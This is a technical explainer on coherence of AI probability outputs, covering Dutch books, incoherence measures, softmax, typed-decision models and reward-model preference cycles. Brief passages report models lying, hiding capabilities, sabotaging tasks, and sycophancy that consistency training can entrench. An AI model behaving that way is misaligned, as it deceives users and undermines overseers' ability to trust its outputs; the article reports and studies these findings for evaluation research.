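# Building coherence into AI systems or auditing for incoherence afterward

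## What coherence is and where it can be imposed or tested

A system is coherent if its answers to logically related questions could all come from one set of beliefs. When the answers are probabilities, they must obey the axioms of probability theory. The term goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's work on the foundations of probability in the 1930s. Coherence matters for artificial intelligence because people and programs now combine language models' answers to many separate questions, and a model that handles each question on its own may give inconsistent answers. Developers can build coherence in through the output format, the procedure that selects the words, a later correction step or further training. Or they can leave the model unconstrained and test its answers for contradictions.

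Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, give a simple case of incoherence. A system rates "the claim is supported" at 0.7 and "the claim is not supported" at 0.6. Exactly one of these statements is true, so the numbers should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.3. A user who treats both as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the claim is supported, and 60 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if it is not. Only one ticket pays out, so the user spends $1.30 to get $1 back. A set of bets at a forecaster's stated probabilities that guarantees the other side a profit is called a Dutch book.

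A sure loss in this sense need not be an actual loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. But an automated pipeline with incoherent probabilities can malfunction without any bookmaker. Suppose a program publishes a claim when the probability of "supported" exceeds 0.5 and withdraws it when the probability of "not supported" exceeds 0.5. If those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the program is told to both publish and withdraw the claim. If the programmer wrote only one of the rules, whether the claim is published or withdrawn depends on which wording the programmer happened to pick.

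### Coherence, accuracy, calibration and alignment

The probability axioms say that no probability is below zero, that a statement that must be true has probability 1, and that when A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. It follows from the second and third axioms that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1.

Accuracy is closeness to the truth. For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many cases. For example, about 70 percent of the statements to which a calibrated forecaster gives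 0.7 turn out true.

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still be very inaccurate. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 percent. Every answer follows from that one belief, so no set of questions will expose a contradiction, but the Brier score on whether a given stock will rise by that amount will almost surely be 1, the worst possible. An incoherent forecaster can also be more accurate than a coherent one. A forecaster who gives 0.95 to a true statement and 0.15 to its negation is incoherent, because the two probabilities sum to 1.1, but has a better Brier score (0.0125) than a coherent forecaster who gives 0.5 to both (0.25).

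A predictor can also be calibrated without being coherent, and vice versa. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) constructs a predictor for an event that happens half the time. It assigns the event a probability of 0 or 1 and is always right, but it always assigns a probability of 0.5 to the event not happening. Each series of predictions is perfectly calibrated on its own, but in every case the two probabilities sum to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. Kato proves that calibration guarantees coherence only on average, and here the averages do sum to 1. Conversely, a predictor whose probabilities are always coherent can be arbitrarily badly calibrated.

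Calibration is also different from accuracy. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model which always states its overall success rate as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but users can't use that confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If its success rate is 70 percent, its Brier score is 0.21. A forecaster who assigns 0.9 to everything true and 0.1 to everything false gets a better score of 0.01 but is miscalibrated, because the events rated at 0.9 happen every time.

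Misalignment is behaviour or aims that differ from what developers and users intend. Researchers have recorded advanced models lying, hiding capabilities and sabotaging tasks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that many of the most worrying cases come from staged experiments. A coherent model can still be misaligned. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) observes that a model can satisfy every axiom of expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, and so act on one well-defined set of probabilities and one of preferences, while both are terrible. Nor does incoherence necessarily indicate misalignment, since an incoherent forecaster may just be bad at arithmetic.

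In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) use model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to show a known fault so that they can test methods on it. They test one kind for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In one example, the user proposes that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6), and the model fails if it confirms the answer. A model that confirms every such error is consistently misaligned. Misalignment is stable if it persists when the situation changes, and brittle if it does not.

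"Incoherence" here has de Finetti's sense, but this literature also uses the word in a second sense. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated runs of the same task. It associates misalignment with the errors a model makes the same way every time. A model that answers 0.7 and 0.6 on every run has no error-incoherence, but it is still incoherent in de Finetti's sense.

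### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti connected the betting picture to the axioms in 1931, in a result that *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) places at the start of the modern theory of arbitrage. Andrews gives it in a form suited to language models. Take a finite list of events and a stated probability between 0 and 1 for each. Two conditions are then equivalent:

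1. No combination of bets at the stated probabilities loses money for the forecaster in every possible state of the world.
2. Some probability measure, defined on all the events that one can build from the list with "and", "or" and "not", agrees with every stated number.

One half of the proof is short. If a probability measure agrees with the stated numbers, each bet at those prices has an expected profit of zero under that measure, and so does every combination of bets. No combination can therefore make a profit in every state, since its average profit would then be positive. Philosophers call this half the converse Dutch Book theorem, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955. The other half is geometric. Each possible state corresponds to a list of ones and zeros showing which events happen in it, and the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of those lists.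 These averages form a convex solid. For any forecast outside the solid, a plane separates the two, and the direction perpendicular to that plane gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

Philosophers still dispute what the theorem proves about rational belief. Someone who has no idea whether a complicated formula is a logical truth seems reasonable in giving it a probability of 0.5, but stricter versions of the axioms require 1 or 0. For testing AI systems, this dispute matters less than two practical consequences that Andrews draws. A tester can check the first condition from the answers and their logical relations, without knowing the outcomes. And because the conditions are equivalent, if no Dutch book can be made against a set of answers, those answers will pass every other coherence test.

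### The largest guaranteed profit

The theorem yields a yes or a no. Andrews and Sarkar use it to measure degrees. First list the finest outcomes that the events can distinguish, numbered $j = 1, \dots, m$. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model states for event $i$. A bettor who stakes $b_i$ on event $i$ pays $b_i p_i$ and receives $b_i$ if the event happens; a negative stake is a bet against it. The measure of incoherence is

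$$\ell_\infty(p)=\max_{|b_1|+\dots+|b_n|\le 1}\;\min_{j}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome $j$, the minimum is the profit in the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum is the highest worst-case profit that any allowed choice of stakes can achieve. The cap on total stakes is necessary because otherwise the bettor could double any profit by doubling every bet. The expression is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

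The same number has a second meaning. The worst outcome for the bettor is also the worst weighted average of outcomes, so one may let the minimum run over probability distributions $\pi$ on the outcomes instead. The vector $M\pi$ then lists the coherent probabilities that $\pi$ implies for the events. A minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places. Once $\pi$ is fixed, the bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the event where $M\pi$ and $p$ differ most, and earns exactly that difference. Hence

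$$\ell_\infty(p)=\min_{\pi}\;\max_{i}\;\bigl|(M\pi)_i-p_i\bigr|.$$

The guaranteed profit per unit of stake equals the distance from the stated forecast to the nearest coherent one, measured as the largest change to any single answer. For 0.7 and 0.6, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, which changes each answer by 0.15. The bettor sells half a ticket on each statement, collects 0.35 and 0.30, pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.15.

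Andrews and Sarkar give a less obvious example from their study of stock-return forecasts. A model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 on a standardised scale, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The third range combines the first two, so its probability should have been the sum of theirs, 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part, at a total cost of (0.4000 + 0.3833) / 3 = 0.2611, and sells a third of a ticket on the whole for 0.8167 / 3 = 0.2722. If the return lands in either part, the bettor's ticket on that part pays what the bettor owes on the whole. If it lands outside both, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111. The nearest coherent forecast raises each part by 0.0111 and lowers the whole by the same amount, giving about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056.

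Reading the violation as a distance shows that rounding alone cannot explain it. The model reported its answers to four decimal places, so rounding moves each answer by at most 0.00005 and can create a profit of at most 0.00005. The violation is over two hundred times that size.

The size of a violation depends on conventions. The simplest measure is a residual, the amount by which an identity fails, which is 0.3 for the first example and 0.0334 for the second. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, had already divided the sure loss by the size of the bets and considered several ways to define that size. Kato caps each stake separately, which makes the distance a weighted average of the changes to all the answers instead of the largest change. Kato credits De Bona and Finger (2015) with the result that the distance equals the Dutch-book profit. Figures from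 two studies are therefore comparable only if the cap and the questions match. The questions must match because adding events to the set can raise the profit but never lower it, and the profit is always zero when there is only one question about an uncertain event.

Kato proves that, without further assumptions, incoherence in a set of answers never shows which answer is wrong. If the answers are 0.7 and 0.6, the first could be right and the second 0.3 too high, the second could be right and the first 0.3 too high, or both could be wrong.

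### From question to answer in a language model

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text of a question, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A decoder then selects either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the answer is complete. Ordinary software then extracts the part the user wanted and may rescale or round it before passing it on.

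Softmax makes probabilities sum to 1 only within a single next-token distribution. The prompts "Is the claim supported?" and "Is the claim not supported?" produce separate distributions, and softmax does not constrain one by the other.

A model can give different probabilities for the same question, depending on how they are obtained. Li and colleagues tested two methods on Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model. In the first, they added up the probabilities of all the variants of "yes" as the first token of the reply, did the same for "no", and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. If the variants of "yes" hold 0.63 of the probability, those of "no" 0.27, and other tokens 0.10, the rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.7. The total before rescaling, 0.90 in this example, is the feasible mass, the share of the model's next-token probability that falls on tokens a constraint allows. Its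 median in their data was 0.968. In the second method, they asked the model to write its probabilities as text. The probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to about 0.74 on average with the first method and about 1.05 with the second.

So the method of reading the answer contributes to the incoherence and may reverse its direction. Matta and colleagues rightly conclude that a violation shows that the model lacks coherent beliefs, that the method doesn't report them faithfully, or both, and that further tests are needed to tell these apart. Andrews and Sarkar likewise treat coherence as a property of responses, which may not correspond to beliefs in any deeper sense.

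Developers can intervene at several points along this path, and testers can take measurements at the same points.

| Stage | Ways to impose coherence | What a tester can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reward the model for agreeing with itself | Agreement on questions outside the training set |
| Wording of the question | Ask one multiple-choice question instead of several yes/no questions | Agreement between the two forms |
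| Token probabilities | Rescale over the permitted answers | Feasible mass before rescaling |
| Decoding | Block tokens that would break a rule | How often the model would have broken the rule |
| Post-processing | Replace incoherent answers with nearby coherent ones | Distance between the raw and the corrected answers |
| Final answer | None | Agreement across separately asked questions |

A structural guarantee is a feature of the output format, the decoder or an added layer that makes a given kind of incoherence impossible. One example is a repair layer, which replaces a model's incoherent answers with nearby coherent ones. Consistency training trains a model to give consistent answers across prompts, samples or formats, usually without correct answers as labels. It makes contradictions less likely but does not make any of them impossible.

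In an incoherence audit, a tester asks related questions separately and measures how far the answers disagree. A model given all the questions at once can fit one answer to another, so Andrews and Sarkar put each question in their main test to the model in a fresh session. If a repair layer has just enforced an identity, auditing that identity tests the repair layer rather than the model. To learn about the model, the tester needs the raw answers or a held-out check, which is a consistency test that the system was neither trained on nor repaired against.

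### Three effects of a guarantee

A coherence guarantee constrains how a system's answers relate to each other. The faults that matter to users are usually in what produces the answers, such as a misread word, a biased estimate or an unwanted aim. How the guarantee affects such a fault depends on facts that aren't in the answers.

Take 0.7 and 0.6 again, and a rule that computes the second number as one minus the first. The output becomes 0.7 and 0.3. If the evidence warrants 0.7 and the model misread the word "not", the rule corrects the error. If the evidence warrants only 0.1, the stated 0.6 for "not supported" was the better of the two answers. It should have been 0.9, but the rule lowers it to 0.3, which removes the contradiction and increases the error. Lowering both numbers equally, to 0.55 and 0.45, is safer. It reduces the average Brier score over the two statements by 0.0225 whichever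 of them is true. But where the evidence warrants 0.1, most of the error remains, and a later reader no longer sees a contradiction because the numbers sum to 1.

Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They asked it separately about each of three labels, exactly one of which applied, and its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average. Dividing each probability by the total makes the sum exactly 1, but it did not reduce the disagreement with the same model's multiple-choice answers. The average difference was 0.091 before the division and 0.096 after it.

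A guarantee that covers one coherence axiom can also leave visible violations of another. Matta and colleagues estimated a model's confidence in an answer as the share of 16 sampled replies that agreed with it. These shares sum to 1 by construction. But on two-step questions, 31 percent of the time, the model showed more confidence on the whole question than on its second step alone with the answer to the first step supplied. Confidence should never be higher for the whole question, because getting it right entails getting the second step right.

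A guarantee may therefore remove the fault, remove only the visible disagreement, or leave both. Here, a mechanism "hides" a fault if the fault remains but a test that would have shown a sign of it no longer does. A test "reveals" a fault if it shows such a sign, even if it cannot locate the cause. Neither word implies that the system intends anything. Training for agreement can do worse than hide a fault, because the model may come to agree with itself on the faulty answer. Africa and Mani found that consistency training increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it.

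The residual falls whether a fault is removed or only hidden, so telling the two apart requires a separate measurement of the fault itself, against correct answers or observed behaviour. Consistency tests also cannot detect some faults. The forecaster who is certain of the 150 percent rise has a residual of zero before and after any guarantee, which is why Kato reads a result of zero as "not refuted" and never as "calibrated".

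## Outputs normalised by design

When a model chooses among fixed answers, softmax usually turns its raw scores into probabilities. This conversion, called normalisation, by design rules out one kind of contradiction among the options of a single question. It does not constrain answers across separate questions, and it discards information about the scores.

### What softmax discards

Softmax has three steps. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score, adds up the results, and divides each result by the total. For scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of option $i$ is

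$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}.$$

Scores of 10, 9 and 8 give exponentials of about 22,026, 8,103 and 2,981. Their total is 33,111, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 give 2.718, 1 and 0.368, with a total of 4.086, and the probabilities are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The second set of scores is the first set minus 9. Adding any constant $a$ to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^a$, and this factor cancels:

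$$\frac{e^{z_i+a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+a}}=\frac{e^a\,e^{z_i}}{e^a\sum_j e^{z_j}}=p_i.$$

The logarithm of the total, called the log-sum-exp and written $L$ here, is 10.41 for the first set and 1.41 for the second. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives $\log p_i = z_i - L$, so the probabilities and $L$ together determine every score. Without $L$, the probabilities determine only the differences between scores.

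Averaging that equation over the options shows that $L$ equals the average score minus the average of $\log p_i$. The second part depends only on the probabilities and contributes 1.41 in both examples. Softmax therefore discards only the average score, which is 9 in one case and 0 in the other, and no measure computed from the probabilities alone can recover it. *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) makes this point about entropy, a common measure of how spread out a distribution is.

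### Raw scores as a sign of unfamiliar input

A classifier with normalised outputs has to divide all its probability among the labels it was trained on, even when none of them fits. If training raises the scores on familiar kinds of input, a low total score before normalisation could be a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) built a detector on this idea in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. Their "energy" is $-L$, so familiar inputs should have low energy. In a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the highest probability was 1.0 for one such photograph and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, which fits none of the ten labels. The values of $L$ were further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11. They then compared the energy detector with one based on the highest probability, using six collections of unfamiliar images and setting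 each detector's threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar images. On average, the energy detector wrongly accepted 33 percent of the unfamiliar images, and the other detector 51 percent. Averaged over all possible thresholds, however, energy did worse on two of the six collections.

Some of this improvement may come from information that softmax preserves. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that familiar and unfamiliar inputs often have similar average scores but differ in how far the top score exceeds the others. Softmax preserves these gaps exactly, since the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Software loses them when it keeps only the highest probability, or when it rounds to two decimals, which turns both 0.996 and 0.9999 into 1.00.

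*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. A common test for made-up answers samples several replies and measures how much their meanings vary. The test fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer, and in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. For unanimous questions, *Semantic Energy* averaged the raw scores of the tokens in the replies. Across two models and two question sets, a correct answer had a better average than an incorrect one between 59 and 67 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. This signal is weak, and the experiment does not show that it comes from what softmax discards, because the only competing method gives every unanimous question the same value. Ordinary token probabilities might have done as well.

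There is also a theoretical reason for caution. The standard training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly set the average score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that raw scores behave like energies only as a side effect of how training starts and of regularisation, which penalises large weights.

Detection also fails when an unfamiliar input produces high scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that is shown an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that the network uses to separate cats from dogs, the network may classify it confidently. The paper argues that such scores measure uncertainty about which label applies, not whether any label applies. An ambiguous photograph of a real cat may therefore raise a false alarm. *CORE* (2026) calls the confident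 cases a "fundamental blind spot" of every method that uses only these scores.

Raw scores also contain biases unrelated to the input. Some classes get higher scores on everything, so *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average score before computing the energy. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), the best of three simple detectors depended on the network. It was the highest probability for one, the energy for another and the highest raw score for a third. The discarded quantity is worth recording, but it needs testing on each model before anyone relies on it.

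### Ten linked questions for Jev

Some recent models return only normalised answers. The user gives a typed-decision model a text, a question and a list of options, and the model returns only a probability for each option. TypeSafe released Jev, the commercial model introduced above, on 15 September 2026. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed 28 papers on such models from the nine days after the release. They found no evidence that the format itself gives more accurate answers than reading label probabilities from a comparable language model. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, but several open imitations apply softmax only to the scores of the permitted answer tokens.

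Li and colleagues tested whether Jev's probabilities fit together across questions. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels. For 100 items, the labels described whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. For the other 60, they described whether passages from a medical paper supported a "yes", supported a "no" or were inconclusive. The researchers asked ten questions about each item. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. The tenth was a multiple-choice question about which label applied. They stated in every question that exactly one label was correct, so the relations between the answers followed from the text.

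The researchers sent each question to Jev twice, separately from the other questions. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B and read its probabilities in the two ways described earlier, from the first token of the reply and from the numbers it wrote out. The negation residual below is the average distance between 1 and the sum of the probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X".

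| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation residual | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both, of 480 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both, of 480 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Sum of the three yes/no probabilities | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Jev's multiple-choice probabilities always sum to 1, but its three yes/no probabilities for the same labels summed to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

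Random variation explains little of this. Jev's answers to identical requests differed by 0.012 on average, and such noise would produce a residual even in a coherent system. To estimate the size of that residual, the researchers measured how much each pair's sum changed between the two rounds and divided the change by √2, because the difference between two noisy readings varies √2 times as much as a single reading. The result was 0.013, about a fifth of the observed residual.

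Confidence could also distort the comparison, since a model that answers close to 0 or 1 has less room for a residual. On the 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen's first-token method gave similar probabilities to the positive statement, the residuals were 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen, a gap as large as before.

The systems fail in different ways. Since exactly one of three labels applies, the probabilities of the three positive statements must average 1/3, whichever label is correct. Jev's averaged 0.380. Its average for negated statements was close to the required 2/3, so most of its bias comes from assigning too much probability to individual labels. The residual was largest at intermediate probabilities. It was 0.142 when the positive statement had a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that probability was within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

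Qwen's first-token method gave too little probability to all three kinds of yes/no question. For "entailment", it gave 0.11 on average to "the label is entailment" and only 0.42 to the negation. Even on the most confident pairs, the residual was 0.272. Difficulty with the word "not" does not fully explain the shortfall, which was even greater when the question named the other two labels instead.

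Someone who asked Jev only multiple-choice questions would see no sign of its bias towards single labels. The test does not establish whether the multiple-choice format removes that bias or hides it. The negation residual may also partly reflect sensitivity to wording. Jev's answers to "not X" and "either Y or Z", which mean the same here, differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as the residual. The comparison covers only one language model, with its reasoning mode switched off.

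A low calibration error would not rule out such inconsistencies. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested a later version of Jev as a judge of other models' answers. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, was 0.019, the lowest of any judge tested.

### Broad categories, fine categories and a model that ignores its input

Normalised answers can also disagree with each other. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, asked Jev and Laya, a small open model, to classify 2,500 texts in two ways. Each model chose directly among all the specific categories, and separately chose a broad category and then a specific one within it. The probabilities in every answer summed to 1, but on 1,000 requests to a virtual assistant, about 35 percent of Jev's probability would have had to move between broad categories to make the two methods agree.

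When Jev chose a specific category directly for "can you help me pay my electricity bill", it gave the correct one, paying a bill, a probability of 1.00. When asked for the broad category, it favoured "utility" and gave 0 to "banking", where the dataset places bill payments. Combining the two steps therefore gave the correct answer a probability of 0.

Across all the assistant requests, going through broad categories reduced Jev's accuracy from 91.0 to 68.1 percent and raised Laya's from 23.1 to 44.4 percent. The disagreement between the two routes revealed a fault in both models, but the correct labels were needed to tell which route was better.

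A wider audit shows that a coherence score can mislead on its own. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 open typed-decision models against 50 rules of probability and choice. A model passed a test if it missed the rule by at most 0.05. Every model did worst on additivity, which requires the probabilities of related events to add up correctly. When a question was negated by putting "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?" in front of it, the original and negated answers passed only 7 percent of tests. The best model scored 83.9 out of 100 overall. A dummy model that ignored its input and gave every option the same probability scored 89.4, although its accuracy was 39.8 percent, no better than guessing.

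The dummy model passes most tests because equal probabilities remain consistent under rewording, reordering and negation. It fails tests that depend on what the options mean. For example, if two of four options are merged into one, the merged option should get 1/2, but the dummy gives it 1/3 because three options remain.

Developers can therefore easily improve the coherence score without improving the model, by dividing all the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At high temperatures, the probabilities become nearly equal and the coherence score approaches 89.4. Accuracy does not change, because the top answer stays the same, but the Brier score eventually gets worse. Feng therefore reports all three measures together.

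### Preference cycles in reward models

If a model scores each option without regard to the others, softmax also guarantees that the ratio of two options' probabilities is $e^{z_A-z_B}$, whatever else is on the list. CLM, one of the models in Feng's audit, scores options this way. It passed every test in which options were added or removed, and its accuracy was 63.5 percent.

Reward models make the same assumption about preferences. Developers train them on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use them to train a language model to write responses that people prefer. A typical reward model gives each response a single score $r$. The Bradley-Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that people prefer A to B:

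$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

This is softmax with two options. Adding a constant to every reward again leaves the probabilities unchanged, but fitting one score per response can discard more information than just the average.

Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer C to A. The scores reproduce the first figure only if $r_A-r_B$ equals $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. The other two figures require the same value for $r_B-r_C$ and $r_C-r_A$. The three differences would therefore have to sum to about 1.216, but they always sum to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

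The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses scores that make each response's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons against B and 40 percent against C, so if every pair is compared equally often, A wins half overall. B and C also win half overall. The best fit therefore gives all three the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair, so its predictions don't show the cycle.

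The training loss doesn't reveal the cycle either. Predicting 50 percent gives an average log loss of 0.693 whatever people choose. Three responses that people like equally would produce the same scores and loss. A model that could predict 60 percent for each pair would reach a loss of 0.673, but that comparison requires the original choices for each pair.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can match the direction of every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. The two-thirds majorities here come from one distribution over rankings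 and violate no axiom of probability. The Bradley-Terry model thus imposes a stricter rule than coherence, and in this case it removes a real disagreement between people.

Language models' own choices also depart from a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested a condition that the Bradley-Terry formula implies. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A's win rate against C should be at least the higher of those two rates. Every combination of model and dataset violated this condition by more than sampling noise could explain. This is weaker evidence than a full cycle, because the condition can fail while A still ranks first, as when A beats B 70 percent of the time, B beats C 70 percent and A beats C 60 percent. But it is evidence against treating every inconsistency as random error around one ranking.

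Other models can represent preferences that a single score cannot. One approach in the same paper uses several rankings instead of one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a part that a ranking can express and a cyclic part. Earlier models that compare responses two at a time can also represent cycles, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. Ranking 16 responses takes 120 of these comparisons, but only 16 individual scores. Even with a model that represents cycles, a developer who wants one best response must decide how to choose when each option loses to another.

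### The case for normalising, and what to log

Normalisation makes scores usable for decisions. If sending a case to a human costs $1 and missing a harmful case costs $10, the program should send the case whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.1. A raw score of 8 cannot be compared with this threshold, because its meaning depends on the other scores. If exactly one option is correct, normalisation also rules out a Dutch book within the question, and adding the probabilities of several options gives a coherent probability for the group.

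These benefits do not make the probabilities accurate. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) found in *TypedBench* that a hosted typed-decision model was systematically underconfident. When one kind of error was more serious than another, decisions based on the model's probabilities could be worse than taking its top answer. Li and colleagues recommend using the multiple-choice form when exactly one option applies, and never mixing probabilities from different question forms in one decision rule.

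An audit remains possible only if developers keep what normalisation removes:

| What to log | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Raw scores, or log-sum-exp with unrounded log-probabilities | Recovering the average score and small differences between options |
| Feasible mass | Seeing how much probability fell outside the permitted answers |
| Separate yes/no probabilities before rescaling | Finding a total such as 1.14 |
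| Wording, option order, temperature, model version and other questions in the request | Repeating the question and changing one condition at a time |
| Wins for each pair of responses, and who judged them | Finding cycles and disagreements between people |

For Qwen, the feasible mass (the total probability on the permitted answers) was below 0.8 in 29.8 percent of questions of the form "either Y or Z". Excluding these cases reduced the average gap between 1 and the sum of the probabilities for "X" and "either Y or Z" from 0.343 to 0.278. These cases could not have been identified from the rescaled probabilities alone.

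Some models let one question in a request affect the answer to another. Nineteen of Feng's 21 models passed every test for this effect. One of the two exceptions reads all the questions together, and reordering them moved more than 0.9 of its probability in the worst case. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports a similar effect from reordering the options, which makes many initially correct decisions wrong even while overall accuracy stays stable.

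For preferences, win rates alone may not be enough. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), researchers cannot identify the different types of people behind the preferences from comparisons between two responses, and need rankings of three or more.

Users of hosted models often cannot log the raw quantities. Jev returns probabilities rounded to two decimals, so outside testers cannot recover its scores or feasible mass. They can still run an incoherence audit, as Li and colleagues did.

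## Constrained decoding

When the answer is a single label, the model's probabilities need to be rescaled only once, over the few permitted options. Constrained decoding repeats this step for every token of a longer answer, so that the whole text follows a required format. Developers use it when other software will read the output, because one missing bracket in JSON, a common format for structured data, can make the output unusable. It also prevents some contradictions, since a record with one "verdict" field that must hold either "supported" or "not supported" cannot contain both. But the model can still return different verdicts for two wordings of the same question, and the constraint can change which verdict it returns.

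### Masking and rescaling

A developer first defines the permitted outputs with a grammar (rules for building valid text) or a schema (the fields a record must contain and the kind of value each may hold). As *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes, a parser then reads the text produced so far and returns the tokens that may come next. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero, a step called masking, and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, the feasible mass, so that they sum to 1. It then selects a token, adds it to the text and calls the parser again.

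Let $h$ be the prompt and the text so far, $\pi(z\mid h)$ the model's probability for token $z$, and $A(h)$ the set of allowed tokens. The constrained probability is

$$q(z\mid h)=\frac{\pi(z\mid h)}{\alpha(h)}\ \text{ if } z\in A(h)\text{, and 0 otherwise},\qquad \alpha(h)=\sum_{a\in A(h)}\pi(a\mid h).$$

The feasible mass is $\alpha(h)$. If the model gives an opening bracket a probability of 0.02 and the grammar allows nothing else, constrained decoding raises the bracket's probability to 1.

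Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probabilities. At a single step, this ratio is $1/\alpha(h)$ for every allowed token, so the divergence is $-\log\alpha(h)$. Over a whole output, the steps add up:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\Bigl[\,\sum_{t}-\log\alpha(h_t)\Bigr],$$

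where the average runs over the outputs of the constrained decoder. Three steps with a feasible mass of 0.5 contribute 2.08, as much as one step with a feasible mass of 0.125. A long output can therefore move far from the model's own distribution through many moderate changes.

By the same algebra, the probability of a complete valid output is the model's original probability divided by the product of the feasible masses at each step. No feasible mass exceeds 1, so masking never makes a valid output less likely. The largest increases go to the outputs for which masking removed the most probability along the way. Reddy and colleagues describe the bias as a pull towards text that is easy to keep valid, but their formula implies the opposite.

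### Masking is not conditioning

A developer who asks for valid output probably wants the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs and rescaled once, at the end. Masking at every step can produce something very different. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways, and one more token completes it:

| | Start A | Start B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of this start | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a valid ending after it | 0.01 | 0.9 |
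| Probability of this start with a valid ending | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Share of outputs under masking | 90% | 10% |
| Share of outputs given that the output is valid | 9% | 91% |

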